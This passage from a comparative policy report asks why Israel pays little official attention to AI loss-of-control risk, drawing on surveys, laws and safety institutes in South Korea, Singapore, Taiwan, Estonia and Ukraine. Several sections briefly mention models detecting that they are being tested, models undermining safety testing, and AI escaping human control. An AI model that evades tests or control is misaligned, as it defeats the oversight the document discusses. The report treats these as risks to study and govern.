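High-tech salaries alone cannot explain why Jewish Israelis are less likely than Arab Israelis to rate AI a significant threat to humanity. Non-Haredi Jews hold 94 percent of high-tech jobs, so the economic explanation correctly predicts that Jews would worry less. But even if as many as one Jewish adult in seven worked in high-tech and none of them rated AI a significant threat, the Jewish figure would be 49 percent if all other Jews worried at the Arab rate of 57 percent. JPPI found that it was 32 percent. Investors and high-tech workers' relatives also gain from the industry, but nobody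 has measured how that affects their views.

**State revenue** gives officials a reason to protect the industry. CTech's *High-tech's growing influence* reports that the Innovation Authority published tax figures during a round of budget cuts to show that harming high-tech workers would reduce one of the state's main sources of income. About 85 percent of the state's revenue from high-tech comes from taxes on wages, according to CTech, so the treasury loses money when jobs leave even if the companies do well. This plausibly discourages talk of AI's dangers, but no official is known to have given tax revenue as a reason to avoid the subject.

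There is stronger evidence that **companies' interests influence policy**. The Israel Innovation Authority sent its draft AI strategy of April 2026 to the industry for comment. In it, the Authority warned that rules much stricter than American ones would push companies to develop and test products elsewhere. It recommended clear, flexible rules, closer to the American and British approach than to the European one.

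Companies could plausibly carry out that threat. Between January 2019 and March 2026, the share of private Israeli high-tech companies' employees who worked in Israel fell from 69 to 62 percent. Foreign sources fund 47 percent of business research and development, compared with an OECD average of 9 percent, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength* (2026). In the strategy, however, a government agency is arguing for the industry it promotes. Israeli companies are not known to have lobbied against rules on loss of control, and there is no known proposal for such rules that they could oppose.

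The strategy presents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and act at or beyond human level, as a business opportunity. It predicts that any breakthrough will come from Silicon Valley or China and calls for Israeli companies to be ready to turn it into products. It says that "even AGI will need a 'body'," for which Israel could supply the sensors and chips. It mentions safety research once, in a list of advanced work that foreign companies could do more of in Israel.

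Israel does not plan to train the most powerful models, so limits on training them would do it little harm beyond delaying better models for its products. Economic interest therefore explains opposition to broad AI regulation better than it explains silence about the most dangerous systems.

The flow of people from army technology units into companies is well established in cybersecurity but weaker in AI. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute told Sherman in *Israel playing catch-up in AI after two years of war* that someone can take an army cybersecurity course and then start developing a product, whereas AI requires deeper academic research. The Innovation Authority agrees that the army is not yet a major source of AI experts, although a new programme is meant to train about 100 a year during their service.

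Veterans might bring the army's view of technology as protection into the companies they join, but there is no direct evidence that this makes anyone less worried about AI. Security training could just as easily make people more suspicious of AI, since much of the work is finding ways that software fails.

### What the war did to the industry

High-tech output grew by an average of 1.9 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 6.5 percent from 2008 to 2022. Reserve duty took employees away from their companies, sometimes for months, but the output figures do not isolate the effect of these absences. During Operation Roaring Lion, 35 percent of companies told the Innovation Authority that flight restrictions had seriously disrupted their work by preventing them from meeting customers and investors.

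Investment recovered before the fighting ended. Israeli technology companies raised about $14.6 billion in 2025, 30 percent more than in 2024, and roughly a third of that went to companies whose main business is AI. The money was less widely spread than before. There were about 500 funding rounds, in a market where more than 900 companies had once raised capital.

The slowdown had causes besides the war. Technology investment had fallen worldwide, and workers had begun leaving the country over domestic politics. In July and August 2022, an average of 610 high-tech employees a month left Israel for the long term. The figure rose to 867 in the summer of 2023, after the government announced its plan to weaken the Supreme Court but before the Hamas attack, and to 944 in the summer of 2024. About three-quarters of the increase from summer 2022 to summer 2024 therefore came before the war, although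 departures jumped to 1,207 in October 2023.

Some companies gained from the fighting. Ynet reports that defence exports have more than doubled, and the Innovation Authority found that new companies are increasingly active in defence technology. The authority also wants a research institute that would help turn the army's AI into civilian products. More engineers and investors may now have a financial stake in military AI, which would link the economic explanation more closely to the one based on national identity.

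The war also strengthened fears that Israel had fallen behind on AI. Eugene Kandel, who chairs the policy institute RISE Israel, told Sherman that Israel "arrived late" to the preparations for AI after years of political paralysis and war. By July 2026 the technology industry was under pressure from AI, a strong shekel and emigration, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli high-tech faces mounting brain drain amid AI disruption and war strain* (2026).

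AI threatens some of Israel's most successful companies. The Israel Innovation Authority warns that AI agents can do much of what business software does at almost no extra cost. Dependence on the technology sector can therefore make Israelis more afraid of AI, but they fear losing customers to it, and the usual response is to adopt AI faster.

### Whether war and economic interest can be separated

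The effects of war and economic interest on concern about AI risk can be only partly separated. Israel already depended on high-tech before the war, and its software output grew by about 11 percent a year in the decade before 2023. Israelis were also optimistic about AI in 2022, when officials drafted their light approach to regulating it. Economic interest could therefore have kept concern low even without a war.

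Since October 2023, the economic and security explanations have become harder to separate. War spending makes the high-tech sector's taxes more valuable to the state, and military demand creates customers for AI companies. If officials now avoid anything that might slow the industry because they need its taxes to pay for the war, both explanations are right.

Researchers could survey high-tech employees with similar jobs and pay, comparing those who had served long periods in the reserves with those who had not. If the reservists worried less about losing control of AI, the war would be a likelier cause than income, though attachment to the army could produce the same result. Researchers could then compare high-tech employees with people in other industries who had served equally long. Lower concern among the high-tech employees would suggest that income or familiarity with the technology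 plays a role.

### Why the United States still argues about extinction

The United States has a prominent debate about human extinction even though it is home to the largest AI companies and depends on their success. This is a serious objection to the economic explanation, but Israel's greater dependence on high tech weakens it. Israel's high-tech sector has about twice the economic weight of the American one and more than 2.5 times that of the sectors in Austria, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden. By this measure, the United States is closer to those countries than to Israel, so its debate shows little about what happens at Israel's level of dependence.

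The kind of work companies do may matter more than their economic weight. Some of the most prominent American warnings come from people who have worked on the most powerful models, such as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. As of April 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had opened operations in Israel, according to the Israel Innovation Authority. Israeli engineers more often build products with other companies' models, so fewer of them can describe the dangers from inside a leading laboratory or resign from one in protest.

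One exception is Safe Superintelligence, a company led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that works partly in Israel and was founded to build AI that is both safe and far more capable than people. The authority's strategy mentions it, but as proof that a leading AI company worth $32 billion can operate in the country.

The authority wants to attract more such companies, and their arrival would help test why concern is low. If Anthropic or OpenAI opened a large research office in Israel, the country would depend on AI even more, so concern should stay low or fall if the economic explanation is right. If a shortage of local voices is the main cause, concern should rise once some of the office's employees begin to speak publicly about the risks.

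## Five other states under security pressure

South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Estonia and Ukraine all face an armed enemy or prepare for one, but only Ukraine is fighting a full-scale war. If military threat alone kept governments from thinking about losing control of AI, these countries should neglect the subject too. Comparing them with Israel can help separate the effect of war from the effects of threat, technology and military culture.

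Singapore's military tradition is the closest to Israel's. Israeli officers helped build its army after independence in 1965, and it still relies on conscripts, reservists and advanced equipment to make up for its small population. Taiwan depends heavily on technology, since it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. China claims the island and holds large military exercises around it. Estonia has about 1.3 million people and a border with Russia, but its NATO allies have promised to defend it.

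South Korea and Ukraine are larger countries, but each helps to isolate a cause. South Korea has a nuclear-armed enemy, conscription and a large technology industry, but it has not fought a full-scale war at home since the 1953 armistice. Ukraine has fought a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022 and uses AI in its drones, but its economy depends much less on technology than Israel's does.

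### South Korea's security officials and safety institute

South Korea's national security officials have named loss of control as a danger. On 28 March 2025 they met officials from seven agencies, including the defence ministry and the National Intelligence Service, to discuss threats from AI. Wang Yunjong, the deputy national security adviser, warned of "misuse or loss of control of AI systems", according to *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. The agencies agreed to coordinate their policies, with the intelligence service as secretariat.

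Israeli planners mostly fear that the state will have too little AI. South Korean officials in similar roles treated AI itself as a possible threat, which suggests that a security establishment can address that threat rather than divert attention from it. But the South Korean announcement does not define "loss of control", which can have other meanings in defence writing.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute uses the term "loss of control" more clearly. It opened on 27 November 2024, six months after the country hosted an AI summit, and The Korea Times (2024) reported that it would lead national research on risks such as abuse and loss of control. *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, The Asia Business Daily's report on the opening, lists autonomous replication, AI weapons and superintelligence under loss of control, separately from malfunctions and human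 misuse. AI weapons fit awkwardly in that category, but the other two examples are close to what people who fear AI takeover have in mind.

In a 2024 report, the Korean software policy institute SPRi also relayed experts' warnings that superintelligent AI might grow autonomously, escape control and threaten human existence.

Kim Myung-joo, the safety institute's director, described its first two years in an interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* (김, 2026). The institute assessed models from a state project to develop Korean AI, and helped with safety checks before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly began using AI. It also worked with a research body in Singapore to study how to test AI agents.

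Kim wants people to approve any action that an agent could not easily undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. Because nobody can watch every step an agent takes, Kim also wants separate AI systems to monitor agents and wants records kept so that investigators can work out why an agent acted as it did. These measures would help people keep control of AI, but the harms Kim describes are mostly everyday ones, such as students using AI glasses to cheat in the university entrance exam.

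The institute cannot block a release, and developers do not have to let it test their models. Kim said that South Korea would need diplomacy and new rules to obtain access. An Israeli institute would have the same problem, but South Korea's experience suggests that it could do useful work before getting access.

Kim found that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so foreign scores are not enough to show whether it is safe for Koreans to use. If the same is true of Hebrew and Arabic, Israel has a reason to test models itself even if American and British institutes have already done so.

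### A law passed during a political crisis

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. The legal research institute KLRI (2025) gives the English titles of the law's articles. Article 12 concerns the safety institute and Article 32 the "obligation to ensure artificial intelligence safety". None of the titles mentions loss of control.

The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Their operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report on what they do. Korean officials called this a world first, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. But the European Union had applied similar duties to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

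The threshold is high. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters (the values it adjusts in training) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

If each processor performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, Israel's civilian supercomputer, with about 4,000 processors, would need roughly two years to do this. The 100,000 processors in Israel's national program would need about a month. A similar Israeli law would therefore apply mainly to foreign companies at first, but could soon apply to models trained in Israel.

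A second set of Korean rules covers "high-impact" AI, whatever its size. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes systems used in energy, drinking water, health care and transport in this category. Cooley explains that operators must make sure people can supervise the AI and intervene. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's AI directorate, expects AI to run many of the same services within a few years, but has mostly warned about dependence on foreign suppliers.

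The Korean law has exceptions for national defence and security, according to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, so an army program like Lavender would probably fall outside it. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University in Seoul, argues that the law's list of high-impact uses and its computing-power threshold are not enough to manage the most advanced models, whose abilities are broad and hard to predict.

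South Korea enacted the law on 21 January 2025, during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly had impeached him 11 days later, suspending him from office. The security agencies met in March, before the Constitutional Court had ruled on his removal.

This weakens the idea that a bitter domestic conflict and an outside threat are together enough to keep AI danger off a government's agenda. But the Assembly had been working on AI bills long before the crisis, and it may be easier to finish a law during a crisis than to start one, as ALTER's experience with Israel's biological rules also suggests.

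### Racing and testing at the same time

South Korean officials describe AI as a race, much as Israeli officials do. Ha Jung-woo, the vice chair of the presidential AI council, wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. In August 2026, Ha warned that the United States could cut off access to its best models at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The United States had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. In November, Askal made almost the same argument for an Israeli model.

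Despite this way of thinking, policy discussions in South Korea have included loss of control. On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies publicly warned that AI might advance beyond human control. Nineteen days later, Ha's council held a seminar on whether to slow development, iNews24 (2026) reports.

The seminar's participants mostly opposed slowing down. Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the AI company Upstage, said that if South Korea slowed down by itself, it would fall permanently behind and become more dependent on foreign companies. Kim wanted the country to first develop AI that improves itself, and only then consider slowing down along with the rest of the world. People who fear losing control of AI would object to this order, because self-improving systems are among those they most want to limit before anyone builds them.

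Lee Han-ul of the AI security company AIM Intelligence proposed that South Korea develop its own ability to assess and control dangerous models while working with other countries. The council took a similar position. It rejected a slowdown but proposed faster work on verification and control, according to 박 (2026) in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*.

Korean officials accept nearly every step of the argument against restraint but still pay for testing. Framing AI as a race can therefore explain why a government refuses to slow AI development, but not why it has no safety institute.

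It does not seem to require a large public outcry either. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share among the 25 countries surveyed.

### How calm South Koreans are

The 16 percent figure understates South Koreans' concern. Another 61 percent told Pew they were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in any country surveyed, and 22 percent were mainly excited. In total, 77 percent felt at least as much concern as excitement, compared with 55 percent of Israelis.

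Israel and South Korea were nevertheless the only two of the 25 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Poushter and colleagues interviewed South Koreans by telephone and Israelis face to face, which may have affected the answers a little.

South Korea had an unusually low share of people who were mainly worried about AI even though it was not at war, so war is evidently not necessary for such a low share. South Korea and Israel share other features that could matter, including advanced technology industries, conscription and armies that rely on modern weapons. Two countries are too few to show which of these features, if any, is responsible.

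Lack of information may explain some of the Korean result. Only 21 percent of South Koreans had heard or read a lot about AI, below the median of 34 percent. The share was 52 percent among adults under 35 and 6 percent among those aged 50 and over. Some of the 61 percent who felt equally concerned and excited may have had no firm opinion.

Poland borders Ukraine, Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and 37 percent of Poles were mainly concerned about AI, slightly above the median of 34 percent. The figure was 33 percent in Hungary, which also borders Ukraine, and 39 percent in Spain, which is far from the war. These figures give no sign that a nearby war greatly reduces concern about AI.

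They do not rule out a small effect, since Poles might have been more worried if Russia had not invaded Ukraine. Polish families also did not have sons and daughters at the front. Ukraine would be a much better comparison with Israel, but it was not in Pew's survey, and neither were Singapore, Taiwan and Estonia.

### Singapore's research agenda

Singapore has used the danger of losing control of AI to give itself an international role. In 2024 it made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on what safety researchers should study. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them once in use.

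The organisers held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and several leading Chinese scientists on its steering committee, alongside a Singaporean official. Kim Myung-joo and staff from the British and Japanese safety institutes contributed. No contributor is listed with an Israeli, Taiwanese or Ukrainian institution.

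The 2026 document's section on assessing the risk of loss of control calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, clear limits on dangerous abilities, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The document also warns that models which undermine control are already a major problem for safety testing.

The contributors also respond to the fear that safety work helps a country's rivals. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, because a crash hurts both companies. They argue that AI developers and states could share some test methods and risk limits for the same reason. Israel could take part in such work without giving up its military advantage, though it would have good reason to withhold results that revealed weaknesses in its own systems.

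The two documents record what an international group of experts thought. They do not show that Singapore's voters or ministers fear extinction, and Singapore also gains from hosting talks between Americans and Chinese. Whatever its motives, Singapore, a small state with conscription and a strong interest in military technology, put public money and officials' time into a subject that Israel has largely left to individuals and nonprofits.

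Singapore's politicians have also discussed control of AI at home. In September 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Ten days later Digital Minister Josephine Teo called for stronger cyber defences, human oversight and clear limits on AI, according to Chee's *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* (2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was also studying such safeguards because AI was becoming more autonomous.

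Israeli party leaders said nothing about the subject that month, but they were campaigning for an election and Singapore's leaders were not. The contrast would be more significant if it continued into a quieter period of Israeli politics.

### What Singapore's parliament and public ask about

Members of Singapore's parliament have asked about AI that acts on its own. In February 2026 Darryl David asked whether the government had studied sentient AI and could protect defence, finance and transport from a "rogue" system. The digital ministry replied that it had done no studies specifically on sentient AI and that there was no evidence that today's AI was sentient (MDDI, 2026). The reply did not address whether a system without consciousness could escape control.

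Andre Low had asked a better question the previous October, about agents that act autonomously and behave in unforeseen ways. MDDI (2025) replied that broad laws on personal data, fair employment and broadcasting already covered many AI risks. Those laws allow penalties for companies whose AI misuses data or discriminates, but they have little to do with stopping an agent that resists correction.

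Singapore has kept regulation light. In July 2026 another member, Alex Yeo, quoted a government promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" and asked what would justify new rules (MDDI, 2026). Israel also prefers soft rules, so this preference does not explain why it has no known safety institute. An institute that only tests and advises, as South Korea's does, fits easily with light regulation.

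Singapore's public does not appear to have pushed the government into this work. Sagun Trajano, Seet and colleagues surveyed 1,014 adults in May 2024 for *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025). About 65 percent agreed that AI would be used for good, and 51 percent agreed that it would be used to cause harm.

Respondents also listed ways AI would be used for harm. Of their 1,016 answers, 46 percent concerned cybersecurity threats such as scams, 33 percent social effects such as lost jobs and overreliance, 8 percent compromised AI systems and 7 percent military use. There was no category for loss of control. But the question asked how AI would be *used* to cause harm, which implies a human user, so someone who feared that AI would act against everyone's wishes might not have considered that a proper answer.

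Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 81 percent of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54 percent across the countries surveyed and 31 percent in the United States. Israelis expressed similar trust in their own state in a Pew survey. High trust might make citizens less likely to demand action, but in Singapore it has not stopped officials from acting.

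People in some other countries do bring up AI takeover. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Singapore and Poland. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of rivalry between states, and many described AI that "takes control". The poll did not cover Israel or the other four states, and Zhang and Johnson give no separate figures for Singapore or Poland on these points.

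### Taiwan's general principles

Taiwan's AI law does not seem to deal directly with loss of control. Legislators passed it on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. It has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*.

The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sets out seven principles for the government to follow. The two most relevant to loss of control are "human autonomy" and "cyber security and safety". A system that resisted its operators would violate both, but an app that manipulated shoppers would also violate the first, and a badly protected database would violate the second. The names of the principles do not show which of these dangers legislators had in mind.

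Much depends on how officials apply the law. The law requires the cabinet to set up an AI strategy committee and the digital ministry to develop a framework for classifying risks, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The ministry has since issued the first version of the framework, Morrison Foerster reports, and plans to provide tools for testing AI. It has also run an AI evaluation centre since late 2023. Such a centre could test for loss of control, though this one is not known to do so.

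Taiwan faces a serious threat but no fighting at home, so war cannot explain why its law leaves out loss of control over AI. Economic dependence may explain it. Chips bring in much of Taiwan's export income, and many Taiwanese see them as protection because an invasion would cut off supplies that the world needs. Taiwanese people may therefore have both the economic and the security reasons that could lead Israelis to welcome AI.

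Diplomacy could also explain some of the difference. South Korea and Singapore took part in the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul and joined an international network of safety institutes. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it has had fewer invitations and less pressure to build similar institutions. No known survey covers Taiwanese views on losing control of AI.

### Estonia and Ukraine

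Estonia has rules on loss of control because it belongs to the European Union. EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the code of practice that helps them comply lists loss of control as one of them. The European AI Office enforces these duties, so Estonia has access to much of what a national safety institute would provide. Estonia has no known institute of its own.

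A country can therefore gain protection even if its own politicians pay little attention to the danger. Israel has no such arrangement, because the statements it joined at Bletchley and Seoul give it no office that can demand answers from a developer.

Estonian companies make unmanned military vehicles, some of which have been used in Ukraine. EU law on AI does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. Estonia's defence officials have an obvious interest in machines that can help a tiny army hold off a large one, much like the Israeli officers who wanted technology to make up for having fewer soldiers. The Estonian officials are not known to have discussed AI escaping human control.

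Estonia's government named its AI programme after the *kratt*, a creature from folklore that people build out of household objects to do their work, and which turns on its owner if left idle. The choice of name suggests that officials know the fear of a creation turning on its owner well enough to joke about it, but it isn't evidence that this fear influences policy.

Estonia could also help test whether prominent local advocates increase public concern about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of the video-call company Skype, is one of the world's best-known funders of work on existential risk and contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. If a shortage of prominent advocates keeps concern low, Estonians should worry more about loss of control than people in similar countries such as Latvia and Lithuania. No known survey has measured this. Much of Tallinn's work on the subject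 takes place abroad and in English, so many Estonians may not have followed it.

Ukraine is the most important case for the claim about war, but the evidence there is the weakest. Like Israel, it signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement while at war. Its digital ministry chose to start with voluntary guidance and later prepare a law similar to the EU's. Ukraine hopes to join the EU and would then have to apply the EU's rules on powerful models. It has no known AI safety institute.

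In defence, Ukrainians discuss AI largely as a way to fight a larger army. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so developers have built software that recognises a target and guides the drone for the last part of its flight. In many of these cases the operator still chooses the target, but each attack that succeeds after the link fails is a reason to build drones that need less human control.

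The same pressure could make Ukrainians more worried about AI, because they see what machines can do without an operator, or less worried, because the machines help keep them alive. Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that the Ukrainians who suffered most from the war worried more about the climate, but that is weak evidence about their views on AI. No known survey covers Ukrainians' views on losing control of AI.

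### The six states compared

The table combines official statements with surveys that asked different questions, so its opinion figures do not form a ranking:

| State | Security situation | Public concern about AI | AI safety institute or equivalent | Loss of control in law or official statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | At war since October 2023 | 21% mainly concerned in 2025 | None known | In international statements it joined, but not in the main provisions of its national program |
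| South Korea | Armistice since 1953, nuclear-armed enemy | 16% mainly concerned in 2025 | Yes, since 2024 | Named by security officials and studied by the safety institute |
| Singapore | At peace, with conscription | 51% in 2024 expected AI to be used for harm | Yes, since 2024 | Named in the research agenda it organised; prime minister insists on human control |
| Taiwan | Under threat from China, no fighting | No comparable survey known | Evaluation centre, but no known safety institute | Law covers human autonomy and safety in general |
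| Estonia | Borders Russia, protected by NATO | No comparable figure known | European AI Office | Named in the EU's code of practice |
| Ukraine | Full-scale war since February 2022 | No comparable survey known | None known | In international statements it joined |

South Korea and Singapore have funded work on AI safety despite living under threat. South Korea did so even though few of its people were mainly worried about AI. Military threat and low public concern, even together, therefore do not explain why Israel has no known AI safety institute.

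South Korea and Singapore also count against some other simple explanations. South Korea depends heavily on technology exports and talks about an AI race, yet it regulates the most powerful models. Singapore, like Israel, relies on military technology to make up for its small size. Neither country leads the world in building AI models, so Israel's lack of a leading AI company is not a good reason to ignore the subject.

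Institutes may also give a country local public figures who talk about AI risk, which Israel lacks. Kim Myung-joo's job is to think about what could go wrong with AI, and Kim explains it to Korean journalists in Korean. The closest Israeli official is Askal, whose main task is to speed up the country's use of AI. But governments may set up institutes because people in their countries have already raised the issue.

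### How much Ukraine adds to the case for war

Ukraine's resemblance to Israel gives the war explanation a little support. The two states at war have no known safety institute, while two of the four states that are not at war have one. But if the two institutes were distributed among the six states at random, there would be a 40 percent chance that neither would be in a state at war:

(4/6) × (3/5) = 0.4

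Even a perfect pattern would not be very convincing. If all four states at peace had institutes and both states at war had none, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 15, or about 7 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold social scientists usually use. The six states are also not a random sample, so this calculation only illustrates how little six cases can prove.

Ukraine also differs from Israel in ways that could explain why it has no institute, even if war had no effect on attention. It is much poorer, depends on foreign aid, and expects to adopt EU rules. Israel could pay for an institute much more easily, even during a war.

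Taiwan makes the war explanation harder to defend. It is at peace, can afford an institute and has just passed an AI law, yet it seems to discuss loss of control no more than Israel does. If Taiwanese officials regularly discuss the danger in Chinese, this objection will disappear. A single active programme on loss of control in Kyiv would weaken the war explanation further, since it would show that a country can do such work during a full-scale war.

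Some of the missing information on public opinion may already exist. Charts reproduced by Stanford HAI show that the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues included Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Estonia, but not Taiwan or Ukraine. Researchers could compare how worried people in those four countries were about AI, using answers to the same questions from the same dates. They would still need new surveys in Ukraine, and would need to ask about loss of control over AI in every country.
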